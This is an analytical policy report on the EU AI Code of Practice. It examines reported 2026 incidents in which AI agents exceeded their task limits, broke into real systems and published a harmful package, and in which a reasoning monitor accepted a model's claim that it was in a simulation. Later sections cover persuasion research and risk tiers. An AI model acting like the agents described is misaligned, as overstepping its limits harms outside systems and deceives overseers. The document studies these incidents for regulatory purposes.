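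In July, Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September after concluding that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. It now attributes the behaviour to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. METR has agreed to investigate these cases too.

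Anthropic's researchers also reran the models from partway through the transcripts with altered evidence. This comes close to testing whether people can "reliably direct" them. Claude Mythos 5 had published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. In the reruns, stronger hints that its surroundings were real barely changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model had stopped by itself when it realised that it was attacking a real system, but in most reruns it carried on.

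### Cyber offence, loss of control or a near miss

The Code defines cyber offence in terms of "enabling" attacks, and in these cases there was no attacker to enable. The agents' skill is still evidence of what a criminal could do with them, so a signatory should consider it when assessing cyber offence. But a signatory that assessed the incidents only as cyber offence would learn little about what the model does when nobody asks for an attack.

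| Label | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Evidence of skill, but no attacker used them | The same, on a smaller scale |
| Loss of control under the Code, if one lost ability is enough | Yes, because they ignored the limits on their task for days | Yes for Mythos 5; doubtful for Opus 4.7 |
| Loss of control under the Code, if people must lose all three | No sign of it | No sign of it |
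| Loss of control in the International AI Safety Report's sense | No | No |
| Near miss | Not for a cyberattack, which happened; possibly for something worse | The same |

Loss of control is the better label for OpenAI's case because OpenAI failed to keep the agents within their limits. The investigators reported no sign that the agents resisted being shut down. Many of their runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face cut off the rest a day later.

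Opus 4.7 is the hardest case. Its instructions never said which systems were in scope, and it responded when researchers made the limits clearer, so the problem seems more likely to be poor instructions than a model that people can't control.

The Code's glossary defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have materialised but didn't. The break-ins did happen, so calling them near misses would understate them. They could still count as near misses for something worse, because people might have died if the agents had reached a hospital's systems through the same sort of accident.

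Classifying an incident as loss of control doesn't change how quickly a signatory must report it. Measure 9.3 sets deadlines by outcome. A serious cybersecurity breach requires a first report within five days of the signatory learning that its model was involved, whether a criminal directed the model or it acted without direction. The five days start later if the signatory isn't looking for incidents. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August, after an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

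The incidents also show that thorough testing for one mandatory risk, cyber offence, can create a risk of another, loss of control, unless the test environment is sealed. To measure how much a model could help a cyberattacker, evaluators switch off the safeguards that would normally block such help. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on one of its released models would have stopped its three main incidents, but the tests had deliberately run without them.

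### Measuring a tendency

The sources listed in the Code's definition of loss of control include both capabilities and propensities. Appendix 1.3 lists self-reasoning, self-replication and self-improvement as capabilities, and misalignment, power-seeking and resistance to goal changes as propensities. It lists deception as both, since a model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to.

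A model that wants out but lacks the skill stays where it is, and so does one with the skill but no such inclination. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent tests a year and accidentally leaves a way out in one test in every thousand. If the model tries to use it 80% of the time and succeeds in half its attempts, the result is:

100,000 × 0.001 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 40 escapes a year

If the model tries only 30% of the time, the number falls to 15. If the company then runs four times as many tests, the number rises to 60, which is higher than at the start, even though the model tries less often.

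Anthropic reports that in a simulated version of its worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. These rates are for a single scenario designed to tempt the models, so they don't show how often the models would act this way in ordinary use. The newer models also took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, and nobody knows how they would have behaved in a real one.

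This problem is worse for loss of control than for the other risks, because the model being tested can distort the results. The Code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. Anthropic encountered a milder version of this with a monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Separate monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

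Anthropic's rates also bear on whether loss of control is specific to high-impact capabilities. The tendency they measure fell from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, which the company rates at least as good at cyberattacks, so it doesn't simply rise with capability. A lawyer could object that the drafters took discrimination off the mandatory list for much the same reason but kept loss of control, which also depends heavily on propensities.

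The objection fails because a chatbot from 2023 could not have carried out these break-ins, whatever its tendencies. Loss of control depends on frontier capabilities as well as bad tendencies, whereas a biased hiring tool needs no frontier capabilities. Still, a signatory that measured only capabilities would miss the part of the risk that comes from a model's tendencies, including any improvement in them from better training.

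### The AI Office's inquiries

In October, Henna Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel that the AI Office had sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world. According to Constantin, Virkkunen said the requests cover three topics: security and whether models run in environments they can't break out of, external evaluation, and the monitoring of how people use models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

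According to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc summarises, the Commission had not yet opened the expected formal investigations as of 6 December, and the decision might slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. One possible charge, according to Bloomberg's sources, was that the incidents amounted to a failure to assess risk during internal research.

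OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about three weeks before the Commission's power to impose fines took effect on 2 August. The duties already applied, but a company could object to a fine for what it did in July. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a failure continued into August.

### Whether the Act covers tests

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on models before they go on the market or into service (quoted by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly doesn't apply to such activity and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's commentary for the think tank Centre for European Policy, also concludes that the attack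 probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews the opposing view. The official said the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "as was the case for Hugging Face", which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

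The comparison explains why the EU should care about a model escaping, but it is a weak argument about what Article 2(8) means. The exemption ends when a company puts a model on the market or into service, and an escape doesn't count as either. Similarly, a law that exempted laboratory research on viruses wouldn't start to apply because a virus escaped, unless the law said so.

The exception for testing in real-world conditions doesn't help much either. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes such testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval, to gather data and check that a system conforms to the rules. An accidental break-out doesn't fit that description. A separate incident reported in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) comes a little closer, since the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately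 gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, during which the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. But the institute was studying the model's abilities, not checking whether a product complied with EU law.

OpenAI has another defence in the definition of a general-purpose model. Article 3(63), reprinted in *AI Act Documents*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI's technical report says the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release. If so, Article 55 may never have applied to that model, however capable it was.

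Recital 97, also in *AI Act Documents*, complicates this defence. It exempts purely internal uses that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights, but under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. It also excludes models used before release *solely* for research, development and prototyping. A company that also used its prototype for everyday work, such as writing code for its products, would have a weaker claim to this exclusion.

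Apollo Research reads the exemption in Article 2(8) as covering only the period before any deployment, internal or external, so everyday use inside the company would end it. However, it notes that the Act's rule on scope mentions only placing general-purpose models on the market, so a company could argue that internal use never brings a model under the Act. Internal use can begin long before release. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for about six months before releasing it.

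Anthropic may be more legally exposed than OpenAI, even though its incidents were smaller. Its tests of Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were part of preparing the models for release. A provider that places a model on the EU market must have assessed the systemic risks stemming from the model's development, and Article 2(8) doesn't excuse a poor assessment once the model is on the market. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Because the evidence was in the company's own transcripts, the Commission could ask whether the audits should have caught it, without having to claim that the Act covers the tests themselves.

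It could make a similar argument about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran some of the agents in the benchmark, if that model reached the EU market. The prototype that did most of the damage would still not be covered. Companies would then face the fewest duties for models they consider too experimental to sell, although such models can break into other people's computers just as well as commercial ones.

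### The Code's duties before release

On its face, the Code also applies before a model goes on the market. In recital (a), signatories recognise that they should assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They commit to running lighter evaluations at trigger points, which they might define by training computation, stage of development or the tools a model can use. Measure 4.2 makes both development and release conditional on signatories finding the risks acceptable.

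The security commitments also apply before release. They are meant to keep the risks from unauthorised access and theft acceptable, and the glossary's definition of insider threats includes hostile operations by AI models, such as a model copying itself out of secure storage. The drafters evidently considered that a model might work against its developer from inside the company, although these measures mainly serve to stop the model from escaping or being stolen rather than to protect outsiders from it.

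A signatory that runs a capable model in a badly sealed environment has therefore probably broken its commitments, even if Article 2(8) exempts the activity from the Act. But the Commission enforces the Act, and a voluntary code can't add to it. The Code defines "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk and gives the Act's definitions precedence. If Article 3(63) excludes a prototype, the Code's duties may not apply to it either.

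If Article 3(63) excluded every unreleased model, recital (a)'s reference to development before release would have almost no effect. The recital makes more sense if the exclusion covers only models that a company uses solely for research. The company would then have the full set of duties for a model it is preparing to sell, even before release. This reading also fits Article 55, which refers to risks that stem from development.

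Even if a test is exempt, its results can create obligations for the company. Serious incidents and near misses involving a similar model can require a signatory to update the Model Report for a model it already sells and to reassess its whole Framework. If a prototype breaks out of a test and the company's commercial model had much the same training, the company has reasonable grounds to doubt its earlier finding that the commercial model's risks were acceptable. If it did nothing, the Commission could act on the commercial model without bringing a case about the prototype.

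### How well the Code fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act is poorly suited to agents because it assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the law can divide responsibility neatly between the companies involved. These assumptions are all harder to sustain for an agent that plans, adapts and picks up new tools.

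They are kinder to the Code. Its risk sources include learning new tasks, colluding with other AI systems and failing to coordinate with them, all of which matter more for agents than for chatbots. Signatories must test models in an open-ended way and try to draw out their full abilities. Gardhouse and colleagues take this to include running a model as an agent with tools and a goal to pursue over time. (They do overstate the Code's legal weight, repeating the common mistake that following it brings a presumption of conformity.)

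They mainly doubt that a provider can foresee all of its model's dangers, because some arise only after another company has given the model particular tools and deployed it. They also worry that the Code leaves much to companies' own judgement and that regulators lack the expertise and money to check those judgements.

The incidents of 2026 support part of this argument. Distance between provider and user was not the problem in OpenAI's case, because its agents broke out of the company's own test environment, where it could see far more than it could of a customer's software. Distance mattered more in Anthropic's cases, where an outside partner had built the exercises and the misconfiguration was in the partner's environment. Anthropic has since set requirements for partners to meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

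The Hugging Face attack points to a weakness in testing models separately, which Gardhouse and colleagues touch on when they criticise regulation built around individual models and systems. The investigators found that the agents, which ran on more than one model, together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. A signatory could test each model separately, find that a single agent gives up on an impossible task, and conclude that the risk is low. The Code lists collusion as a possible source of risk, but it doesn't expressly require a test with hundreds of agents at once. The AI Office could ask for one under the Code's requirement for state-of-the-art evaluations.

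Supervision has to work at the same scale. Küsters notes that finding a suspicious passage in one agent's reasoning is very different from monitoring millions of records and raising an alarm in time. The Code's monitoring section mostly concerns models already on the market. For earlier stages, the Code lists incident-monitoring tools for agents only as an example of a possible safeguard.

Virkkunen said in June, before the break-ins became public, that the Act needed no update for agents because it is technology-neutral and already covers them, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). She is right about agents on sale in the EU, but it is much less certain that the Act covers an agent that a company never meant to release. The AI Office can't remove that uncertainty by improving the Code, but the legislature could by limiting the Article 2(8) exemption to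 tests that stay inside the laboratory.

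## Assessing harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation is the only mandatory risk that concerns what people believe and how they decide. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines it as the risk from enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The distortion must target large populations or high-stakes decision-makers and can work through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

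Persuasion is the odd item on that list because, unlike a lie, a good argument can improve people's beliefs. A political party that used a model to send five million voters accurate messages about its pension plan would be targeting a large population through persuasion, and its opponents would probably call the result distortion. The Code gives no test for separating distortion from ordinary campaigning. It singles out long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect for particular attention, but neither is a condition for harmful manipulation.

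The definition ends with a warning that these abilities may weaken democracy and fundamental rights, for instance by exploiting people because of their "protected characteristics". None of the other three definitions mentions democracy or rights, so since the drafters took discrimination off the mandatory list, this has been the only specified risk whose definition expressly directs signatories to either. But it covers rather little of the subject. Messages designed to frighten an ethnic minority away from the polls would qualify, but biased hiring software wouldn't, because nobody is trying to change what the applicants think or do.

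### What the definition leaves out

The word "strategic" in the definition of harmful manipulation implies that somebody is pursuing a goal, so the definition doesn't seem to cover unplanned influence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that these exchanges can shift their views. If a popular model leaned slightly to one political side because of its training data, it could influence a great many people without anyone having planned it.

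"Enabling" suggests that the manipulator is someone other than the provider. Yet Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies building persuasive models could tilt public debates themselves by choosing which positions their models argue for. A good-faith reading should include this, since the effect on voters is the same. However, it is hard to imagine a company candidly assessing the risk of its own plan to do this.

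Harm to a single user is outside the definition unless that user is a high-stakes decision-maker, such as a central banker. A chatbot that persuades one lonely person to hand over their savings doesn't qualify, though a fraudster who used the model to do this to a million people might. Dependence on chatbots fits the definition even less well, because people can come to rely on a chatbot for company or advice without anyone setting out to distort their behaviour. A signatory can still identify dependence in its own screening, as a risk to public mental health.

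### Article 5 and the election risks in the Digital Services Act

Two other EU rules cover similar conduct. Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess risks to elections.

| | Harmful manipulation in the Code | Ban in Article 5 | Election risks in the DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Models with systemic risk | AI systems, whatever model they use | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users |
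| Who is affected | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | One person is enough | Civic discourse and elections |
| Means | Persuasion, deception, personalised targeting | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques; exploiting age, disability or a person's social or economic situation | Any, including algorithms that nobody meant to be harmful |
| Harm | No minimum | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Any actual or foreseeable negative effect |
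| Duty | Assess the risk and reduce it if it is unacceptable | Do not sell or use the system | Assess and reduce the risk |

The party sending accurate pension messages would probably not breach Article 5, because it uses no deceptive technique and does voters no significant harm. The provider of its model would still have to consider such campaigns under the Code. The DSA would matter only if the messages went out through one of the large platforms. Article 5 may well ban the chatbot that takes one person's savings, but the Code's definition doesn't cover it.

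Article 5 also covers distortion that a manipulative technique causes even if nobody intended it, so in that respect the ban is wider than the Code. It is narrower in that it requires a distorted decision, and a changed belief that leads to no decision isn't enough.

### Persuasion experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across versions of the experiment, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no persuasive conversation. Combining the most persuasive model, instructions and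 training would have moved them an estimated 15.9 points. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

A shift in opinion doesn't show that anyone's beliefs became distorted, so the team's check of 466,769 of the models' claims is useful. About 81% were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. In the most persuasive setups, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods may have been a by-product of the persuasion rather than its cause, because one model told to invent facts made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

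Much of the public worry is about personalised targeting, which appears twice in the Code's definition. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to confirm that it works. In the study, 900 people held ten-minute debates against GPT-4 or another person. In half the conditions, the opponent knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The odds of greater agreement were 81.2% higher with GPT-4 that had this information than with human opponents who lacked it. This is an increase in odds, not in the number of people persuaded. It turns even odds into 1.812 to 1, so when the two weren't equally persuasive, personalised GPT-4 was the more persuasive 64.4% of the time.

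Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal data isolates the effect of personalisation. The original article reported a significant difference, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that finding in September 2026, in *Author Correction*, after discovering a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with a plausible range from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase, so the experiment can't establish that personal data helped. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues detected an effect of personalisation in the much larger 2025 experiments, but it averaged only 0.43 of a point.

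Opinions about candidates seem harder to change than opinions about policies. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues paired 2,306 Americans with a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports a shift of nearly four points out of 100. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so warning people is evidently not enough to prevent persuasion.

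The experiments published in 2026 compared AI with skilled people. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. In text conversations, AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It also raised more for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. Participants gave about 21p more of a £1 bonus after talking to the AI, and about 7p more after talking to a fundraiser, than after a neutral chat.

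These effects mostly wore off. When the researchers recontacted participants in the opinion experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

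The Code refers to distorting "behaviour or beliefs", and a test of one is a poor guide to the other. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) studied 14,779 people and found that a conversation with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the setups that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions. It also increased signing, but by less than any of the other seven methods tested. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, while signing increased mainly among those who did. A company that measured only opinions could therefore miss a model's ability to mobilise people who already agree.

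### Capability, training or instructions

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. For manipulation, this depends on whether the most advanced models are much more persuasive than weaker ones, and why. The 2025 experiments allow a rough comparison:

| What the researchers varied | Average change in persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in the main training run | +1.59 |
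| A newer GPT-4o of the same size, with different later training | +3.50 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | +2.32 |
| Personalisation | +0.43 |

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that future gains in persuasiveness are more likely to come from later training and instructions than from larger models. But under the Act, a capability counts whether a model acquired it in the main training run or afterwards, so a frontier model's persuasiveness still counts if it comes from later training. The objection is stronger if weaker models can get the same benefit.

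One result suggests that a model below the Act's threshold for systemic risk can be as persuasive as a larger one. Llama 3.1-8B took about 7.5 × 10^23 operations to train, less than a tenth of the threshold. When another model chose among its draft replies, its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that people with little computing power could build persuasive systems beyond the reach of developers' safeguards. However, the model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o, which the team had trained through OpenAI's service. The system therefore depended on a large model that OpenAI could withdraw. The technique might also work with a small model choosing the replies, but this experiment didn't test that.

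In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) see a larger role for general capability in persuasion. They tested seven models on 19,145 people. Conversations with the models raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. An earlier study with an older model had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the change to recent gains in capability.

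Their ranking fits that explanation poorly. Grok 4 had scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on an expert-level exam, yet it was the least persuasive of the four models in the second experiment, at 11.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive, at 18.7. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* found no significant difference between model families, but it had only three to five results for each family and could easily have missed a real difference.

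The same instructions also affect models differently. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-5 simply to persuade, its persuasive effect was 20.4 points. When they told it to rely on information, the effect fell to 11.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 did somewhat better with that instruction. A signatory that tested GPT-5 with only the information prompt would have underestimated its effect by almost half. Because the best instructions vary by model, the Code's requirement to draw out a model's full abilities matters a great deal here.

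Some of AI's advantage over people comes from speed, which isn't an advanced capability, since older models write quickly too. In the debating experiments, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Newer models seem to make better use of their words, since in the 2025 experiments the instruction to use facts added more claims to conversations with GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o than to those with the older GPT-4o.

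Manipulation probably passes, but only narrowly, on the reading that compares levels of risk. Better models are somewhat more persuasive, whereas in cyber offence they complete attacks that earlier models couldn't. Hacker and colleagues count large-scale manipulation among the harms that many kinds of model can cause. If signatories could screen this risk themselves, some would have a reasonable argument for leaving it out. That makes the drafters' decision to keep manipulation and remove discrimination look less principled than it did in theory.

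### Influence campaigns that used AI

A persuasive model changes few votes if few people talk to it. Suppose 20,000 people have a long conversation with a campaign's chatbot and 4% of them change their vote, which gains the campaign 800 votes. A model that was 50% more persuasive would gain it 1,200, but the original model would gain it 8,000 with ten times the audience.

Several early covert campaigns failed to find that audience. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five influence operations, from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, which had used its models to write posts and comments. None scored above two on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread, meaning that they had posted on several platforms without catching on among real users. In 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas for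 several clients and to decide when each account should comment, share or like a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but no post went viral.

AI can still make these operations cheaper. Researchers at Clemson University studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it began using AI. With AI, the site published more, and its articles remained about as persuasive as before. The models it used were far less capable than today's.

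The companies' reports are biased towards operations that somebody caught, so a campaign that persuades people without arousing suspicion is less likely to appear in them. Methods have also changed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. These conversations are much closer than fake comments to what the experiments tested. But it is doubtful how many people will argue about policy with a stranger for 14 minutes, the median in the opinion experiments, without being paid.

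### Whether a provider can measure the risk

A sceptic can say that manipulation is too diffuse to assess by testing a model. The effect depends on the topic, the instructions, the audience and the number of people who take part. It fades, and opposing campaigns may cancel each other out. How much the AI matters also depends on what people would otherwise have heard, and much political advertising is already misleading. A provider can't observe most of this before release, and much of it happens outside the provider's service afterwards.

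Persuasion is unusually easy to measure because trials need only ordinary adults and a chat window. At the roughly £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid, half an hour each from 2,000 people would cost about £12,000 in fees, whereas the trial with novices in a biology laboratory cost $1.9 million. A signatory could afford to run the same test on its new model and an older one, with several sets of instructions, and to check the accuracy of each model's claims. It could also measure what participants do, as well as what they think. That would provide better evidence on Article 3(65) than most companies have for weapons risks.

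Signatories have to work mostly from scenarios when they assess the half of the definition that covers high-stakes decision-makers. The main experiments recruited members of the public, and a randomised trial of manipulation on thousands of ministers and judges is not feasible. A minister might resist a chatbot better than an online volunteer, or might be easier to influence because an adviser already relies on the same model for briefings.

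Manipulation can arguably be a systemic risk even though, as sceptics point out, its effect on each person is small and hard to trace. Suppose half of the 20 million voters in an election ask the same chatbot about politics. If 1% of those users change their vote in the same direction, 100,000 votes move. That could change the result of a close election, even if none of these people felt wronged and no single conversation would alarm someone monitoring it. The damage is to the election as a whole, which is closer to what "systemic" means in finance than a large number of separate injuries.

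This argument is convincing about scale, but it relies on reach more than on advanced capabilities. It also applies equally well when nobody intended the chatbot to favour one side, a case that the Code excludes by using the word "strategic". To assess the danger properly, a signatory would have to combine the effect of one conversation with how many users discuss politics and which way the model tends to push them, which the provider is best placed to find out.

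## Setting risk tiers and deciding on release

Knowing how persuasive a model is, or how well it attacks computers, is not enough to decide whether to release it. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* divides that decision into steps. For each risk on its list, the signatory writes scenarios (Measure 2.2), works out how they could unfold (Measure 3.3), estimates the probability and severity of harm (Measure 3.4) and applies the limits it set in its Framework (Measure 4.1). Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

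For the four mandatory risks, the Code requires limits based on the model's capabilities. It therefore uses capability thresholds to govern risk, which the Act defines by the probability and severity of harm.

### From a scenario to an estimate

Measure 2.2 calls for an "appropriate" number of scenarios in appropriate detail, so each signatory decides how many to write. Risk modelling, which many companies call threat modelling, then turns each scenario into a pathway, a chain of steps that must all succeed before anyone is harmed.

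In an invented scenario, extortion gangs use a model to break into the control systems of chemical plants, and one of them releases chlorine over a nearby town. The signatory might estimate the risk like this:

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 20 | 20 |
| Share that reach the control system | 1% | 5% |
| Share of those that cause a release | 2% | 2% |
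| Expected releases a year | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Deaths per release | 50 | 50 |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.2 | 1 |

With the model, a release happens about once every 50 years instead of once every 250. Testing the model mainly helps the signatory estimate the share of gangs that reach the control system, and the signatory has to estimate the other inputs separately.

The Code would also accept an estimate in words, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". That might be more honest when the numbers are this uncertain, but it could hide the model's effect completely, because one release in 250 years and one in 50 are both "unlikely".

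This scenario falls under two of the mandatory risks, cyber offence and CBRN. A typical chemical weapons test would miss it, because the gang doesn't need help making chlorine when the plant has already made it. A cyber test would detect the skill at breaking in, but the cyber team might estimate the damage as only a ransom and a few days of lost production. If each team assumes that the other has counted the deaths, both assessments will leave them out.

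Signatories could also count a scenario twice if it involves both cyber and CBRN risks. Measure 4.1 requires a judgement on the model's overall systemic risk as well as on each risk, but gives no method for combining the individual risks. A signatory that simply added its cyber and CBRN estimates would count one expected death a year from such a scenario as two. The sensible course is to check the scenario against the limits for both risks but include its harm only once in the total.

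### Four risks sorted in four ways

The mandatory risks overlap like this because the drafters categorised them by different criteria. CBRN is a class of weapon, cyber offence is an activity, harmful manipulation is a means of influencing people, and loss of control is a condition people can end up in, whatever the cause. If a model deceived the ministers who were deciding whether to shut it down, the case would involve both manipulation and loss of control. If it had first broken into their email, the case would also involve cyber offence.

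Some overlap is useful, since one team may notice a scenario that another has missed, but the gaps are more worrying. Appendix 1.3 lists the ability to help people acquire "other such" weapons as a source of risk, alongside CBRN capabilities, but the mandatory CBRN risk leaves those weapons out. A model that helped someone build large conventional bombs would therefore fall outside all four mandatory risks.

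An unreliable model that opened the wrong gates of a dam would also fall outside the Code's listed risks, provided that nobody had attacked it and its operators could still switch it off. So would an obedient model that a government used to track its opponents, because the government would still control it. Signatories have to consider major accidents and concentration of power when they screen for other risks, but they can decide that neither is systemic.

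### The rule on capability tiers

Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define systemic risk tiers for each risk they have identified. Each tier must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities". The definition may also include propensities, risk estimates or other suitable measures, but these can't replace capabilities. At least one tier must be one the model has not reached, so a signatory whose model reaches the top tier has to define a higher one.

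The measure requires tiers for CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and manipulation. For risks outside this mandatory list, the signatory may use other criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

A signatory that decided discrimination was a systemic risk could limit the gap in interview rates that its model produced in a realistic hiring test, which is close to the harm itself. Oddly, for manipulation, a limit on the number of voters the model might mislead wouldn't be enough. The signatory would also need a tier for how persuasive the model is, even if the number of voters was a better guide to the damage.

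Under this rule, the decision still depends partly on harm, because the signatory must justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable and must take the estimates of probability and severity into account. In the chlorine example, it might set a tier at the ability to break into an industrial control system without human help, and argue that any model below that tier would cause fewer than 0.5 expected deaths a year. If the number of gangs then doubled, the expected deaths would double but the model would stay in the same tier. A signatory that looked only at the tier would miss this increase, which a careful one would see in its next estimate.

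The Code doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. As CSET notes, providers decide that themselves, so one company could set its limit at one expected death a year and another at a hundredth of that.

A company can still release a model that reaches a risk tier if its safeguards make the risk acceptable. Its Framework must outline the safeguards it would need at each tier. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, which gives the AI Office some warning.

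### Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has two thresholds that work much like tiers. The company calls the corresponding capabilities CB-1 and CB-2.

| | Known weapons (CB-1) | Novel weapons (CB-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who the model helps | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
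| What they could make | Chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | New weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of Covid-19 |
| When the model crosses | It can significantly help them make or obtain the weapon and use it | It can replace scarce expertise that perhaps a few hundred specialists have |
| Baseline | None specified | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
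| Anthropic's planned response | Filters, vetted access to unfiltered versions, tests of ways around the safeguards, and security controls | Protections at least as strong across more kinds of use, plus advice to policymakers on detection and response |

Both thresholds concern what the model enables someone to do. The potential damage determines which weapons count, but the number of people who might try to make one doesn't affect whether a model crosses either threshold.

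The fixed baseline for novel weapons is a good choice, because it keeps a series of small yearly improvements from escaping notice.

The two thresholds still leave a gap. A model that helped experienced weapons scientists make a known agent much faster would meet neither CB-1, which concerns people with basic training, nor CB-2, which concerns new weapons. The Code's definition could cover this case, because the model might significantly increase the impact those scientists could have. Neither threshold covers radiological or nuclear weapons.

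The thresholds are also hard to measure. "Significantly help" has no number attached, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it can't yet be highly specific in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This would be a serious weakness in a Framework under the Code, but Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and keeps a separate document for its legal duties.

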